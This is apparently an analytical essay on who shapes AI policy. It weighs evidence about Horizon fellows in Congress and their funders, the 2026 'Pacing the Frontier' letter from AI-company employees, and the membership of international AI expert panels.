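Horizon still says it takes no policy positions and that each fellow's host directs their work. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited fellows. In August 2026 Horizon ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, according to Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026). Horizon has clearly tried to work with both parties, but a person's party does not indicate what they think about the risk of extinction from AI.

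fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon accepts no money from companies or governments. Moskovitz and his wife still supported it generously in the year of the Politico article, when their foundation Good Ventures gave $11.8 million. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Both organisations pass on other people's donations, so these records do not show whose money it was.

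Horizon's rules make it hard for a funder to give a fellow orders, but they do less to limit the subtler influence that comes from choosing who becomes a fellow. A fellow who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may suggest different witnesses for a hearing without anyone asking them to. Stretton's stricter rule would deal with this, but it would also bar most AI fellows from working on AI, and Congress would lose expertise it doesn't otherwise have. Zwetsloot says he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent specialists.

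#### How good is the evidence?

The money and the placements are well documented, and people connected to Open Philanthropy also had access to Congress. In 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risk, as did the head of a Georgetown University think tank whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had confirmed his fears.

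But those hearings do not show that the network shut its critics out. Raji attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum the same month, and civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill with Senator Cory Booker. Politico chose its examples to support its argument, so they cannot show how often each side testified. A fair test would match witnesses to their funders across every AI hearing over several years.

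The claim that fellows changed legislation rests on anecdote. Several hosts told Politico that their fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy, and neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner produced a draft that a fellow had altered. If the aim was to license AI developers, the effort failed, since the United States still has no federal licence for them. The companies that were supposed to benefit also disagreed about licences, which Altman had urged Congress to introduce and Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed because they looked "like picking winners".

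Horizon's matching process could provide better evidence. Most fellows choose among several offers, so some offices want a fellow and don't get one. Researchers could compare the bills, hearings and witnesses of those offices with those of the offices fellows chose. Fellows may prefer offices that already share their interests, so researchers would also need to check what each office was doing before the match.

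### What does a signature prove?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A day later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the number of signatories at 1,224.

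The letter warned, without calling for an immediate slowdown, that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. To judge that warning, it helps to know how much work AI systems already do inside the companies and how they behave before release, which a chief scientist knows but most professors don't.

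A job at an AI company is weaker evidence of other kinds of expertise. The headline figure includes employees in any role, and someone who trains models may not know how to design a treaty or verify China's compliance with it. The 1,134 signatures also don't show what most staff think, because the four companies employ far more people than that. The signatories may have had access to confidential evidence, but readers can't examine that evidence from a short statement.

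Signatories' own interests could also lead them to oppose or support a slowdown. It might reduce the value of their shares, but it might also protect their employers from competitors, much as Raji feared licensing would. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, so they wanted arrangements that would bind their rivals too.

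An employee's warning is most convincing when the employer does not want to hear it. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for the right to criticise their companies. According to The Hill, six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Signing it therefore took less courage, and it is better evidence of what the companies' leaders were willing to accept than of independent dissent among their staff.

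People in the industry also disagreed among themselves. The software developer Simon Willison recounts on his blog that another open letter, published the same month, defended models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later, warning about misuse and authoritarian governments. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, so a policymaker who wanted both openness and a controllable pace would have had to choose between experts with equally prestigious employers.

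#### Who else had asked?

People without such jobs had called for limits earlier, and in far larger numbers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it, over 40 times as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch. According to Axios, sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the campaign to slow AI before company leaders took it up.

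Within a day of the employees' letter, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. Few of the 50,000 could have arranged such a conversation. But the employees also had better timing. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* notes that OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier. The letter also asked for less, and officials could discuss it without agreeing to ban anything. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the attention came from the signatories' jobs.

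### Do company insiders crowd others out?

Raji and other AI ethics researchers worry that company leaders and safety researchers leave little room for anyone else in policy debate. The membership of expert panels only partly supports this concern. None of the International AI Safety Report's writers listed an affiliation with a frontier developer, and more civil society organisations than companies reviewed it. The EU panel consists mainly of academics. The UN panel includes company staff, but also people from many countries that have no frontier developer.

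Company leaders do better at meetings where politicians choose the guests. In the summer of 2026, the G7 countries invited AI executives to join their leaders' discussions at Évian, France, according to Brookings. A few weeks later, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, with the UN panel's first report to inform them. The Geneva meeting represented far more countries, but the executives at Évian could speak directly to the heads of several of the richest governments.

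AI ethics researchers can also keep their seats on a panel and still lose influence, because whoever sets the panel's scope decides which harms it studies. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose scope was narrowed, is the clearest case. Nothing published about the decision shows that companies asked for the change, and Bengio's explanation is reasonable as long as other bodies cover the missing subjects and governments give those bodies as much attention. The UN panel's wider membership makes the first condition plausible. The second depends on governments, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no nominee on the International AI Safety Report's panel and none in an official capacity on the EU's.

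Lists of members and witnesses leave out the people who asked to take part and were refused. The UN panel turned away more than 2,500 applicants. If the UN published their countries, professions and types of employer without naming them, researchers could check whether company staff were more likely to be selected than academics or campaigners with similar experience. Legislatures could publish the same details about people who ask to testify about AI.
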